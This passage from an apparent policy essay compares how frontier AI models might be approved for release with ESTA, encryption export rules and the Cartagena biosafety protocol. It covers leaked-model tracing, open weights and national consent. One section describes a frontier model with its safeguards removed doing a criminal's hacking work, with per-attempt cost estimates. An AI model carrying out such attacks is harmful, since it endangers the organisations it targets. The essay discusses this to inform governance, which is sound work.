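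This works only if somebody receives the warning. In June 2026, 25 Parties had not named an emergency contact, including Brazil, one of the largest growers of modified crops. In 2020, 70% of Parties said they could respond adequately to an accidental release. The committee also found numerous instances where countries had mentioned illegal or accidental movements in their latest national reports without sharing the details through the clearing-house. The public database therefore understates how often organisms spread without permission, and it does not show by how much.

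The escape of a modified organism can be hard to trace. In August 2006 American officials announced that small amounts of LL601, an unapproved genetically modified rice, had got into the country's commercial supply of long-grain rice, although field trials had ended in 2001. Investigators never established how it had spread. Japan and the European Union restricted imports of American rice, and in 2011 LL601's owner, Bayer, agreed to pay American growers up to $750 million.

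Laboratories could recognise LL601 by a known stretch of DNA. In 2020, 87% of the Protocol's Parties said they had reliable access to a laboratory that could detect modified organisms. A hash would not help investigators trace a leaked AI model that someone had retrained or distilled, so they would have to look for less certain signs in the new model's behaviour.

### Comparison with ESTA

| | ESTA | License Exception ENC | Cartagena Protocol |
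|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The destination country | The country of origin | The destination country |
| What the decision covers | One traveller | One product, in any number of copies | One type of organism, for release in one country |
| If officials do not answer | The traveller cannot board | The company may export after 30 days | The exporter must wait, unless the country has chosen otherwise |
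| What can reopen the decision | New records, or a new passport | A change in how the encryption works | New scientific evidence |
| If something goes wrong after entry or export | The government can remove the traveller | BIS can stop further exports but cannot recall copies | Countries warn one another and try to contain the organism |

Clearing a type makes a careful review affordable because it spreads the cost over every copy. If an approval covered ten million users, a $1 million review would cost ten cents per user. The US government could never spend $1 million on screening one ESTA applicant, but an AI authority might reasonably spend that much on a frontier model.

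### Hosted models and open weights

The encryption procedure suits hosted models fairly well. A developer could file a model for review, serve customers in listed countries at once and wait 30 days before serving others. Officials could learn from reports which organisations had bought the versions with the fewest safeguards. They could also have a hosted model switched off, which BIS can't do with exported encryption software.

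Two changes would be necessary. Examiners would need to run a model to learn what it does, whereas a specialist can learn a great deal about encryption from a questionnaire about methods and key lengths. If officials suspect a serious danger, the developer should also wait before serving customers in any country, because a German customer could misuse a model in the first month as easily as a Brazilian one.

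Open weights are more like seeds, which are also hard to recall once they have spread. The Cartagena approach, which settles doubts before the first release and treats silence as a refusal, therefore suits them better than a 30-day deadline. The Protocol also asks countries to try to ensure that an organism is observed for a period suited to its life cycle before its intended use. A developer could similarly offer a model only as a hosted service for several months before publishing its weights.

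But the Protocol lets each country decide only for itself. If Kenya refuses a modified maize that Brazil allows, the refusal can be effective because seeds have to be transported and many plants grow only in certain climates. If any other country allows a developer to publish a file on a public website, people in Kenya can download it as soon as it is published.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 countries decide independently whether a developer may publish a model's weights, and each has only a 5% chance of agreeing. If one approval is enough, the chance of publication is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. If all 40 must agree, the chance is only about 13%, even if each country has a 95% chance of agreeing.

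Real governments would influence one another, so their decisions would not be independent. Even so, national consent would work for open weights only if the few countries with leading developers followed the same rule. The United States and China would both have to take part, but the United States has not joined the Cartagena Protocol.

The time limits would be a problem too. Open-weight models trail closed ones by roughly three to seven months, so a 270-day review could end after someone else had published a model with the same abilities. An AI authority would need to finish most reviews in weeks. Officials in smaller countries would then have little time to do their own tests and would depend heavily on a shared database of other countries' findings.

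### What a single copy can do

In the 1990s American officials warned that strong encryption would help terrorists and other criminals hide from the police. It has, but an encryption program such as PGP only protects the messages its users write, whether these are a criminal's plans or a bank's instructions. Police can sometimes get the same information by searching a phone or persuading someone in the conversation to talk.

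With its safeguards removed, a copy of a frontier model can do some of a criminal's work by searching for flaws in software, writing attacks and trying them on one target after another. AISI estimates that each long attempt with GLM-5.2 costs about $46, so $10,000 would pay for more than 200. Most might fail against well-defended networks, but the attacker may need only one to succeed.

A rule that exempts published files from control is riskier for frontier models than it was for encryption, because a single copy in criminal hands can do more harm. One criminal group with a capable model and enough chips can attack thousands of organisations. A criminal who obtains PGP can hide his own messages, which he could probably have done with another encryption program anyway.

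Opponents of controls can fairly reply that officials exaggerated the danger of strong encryption, and that restricting it made ordinary people less safe. The encryption dispute is a good reason to ask for measurements before restricting a model. It gives less reason to expect reassuring results, because examiners have watched models break into simulated networks, and PGP had no comparable ability to test.
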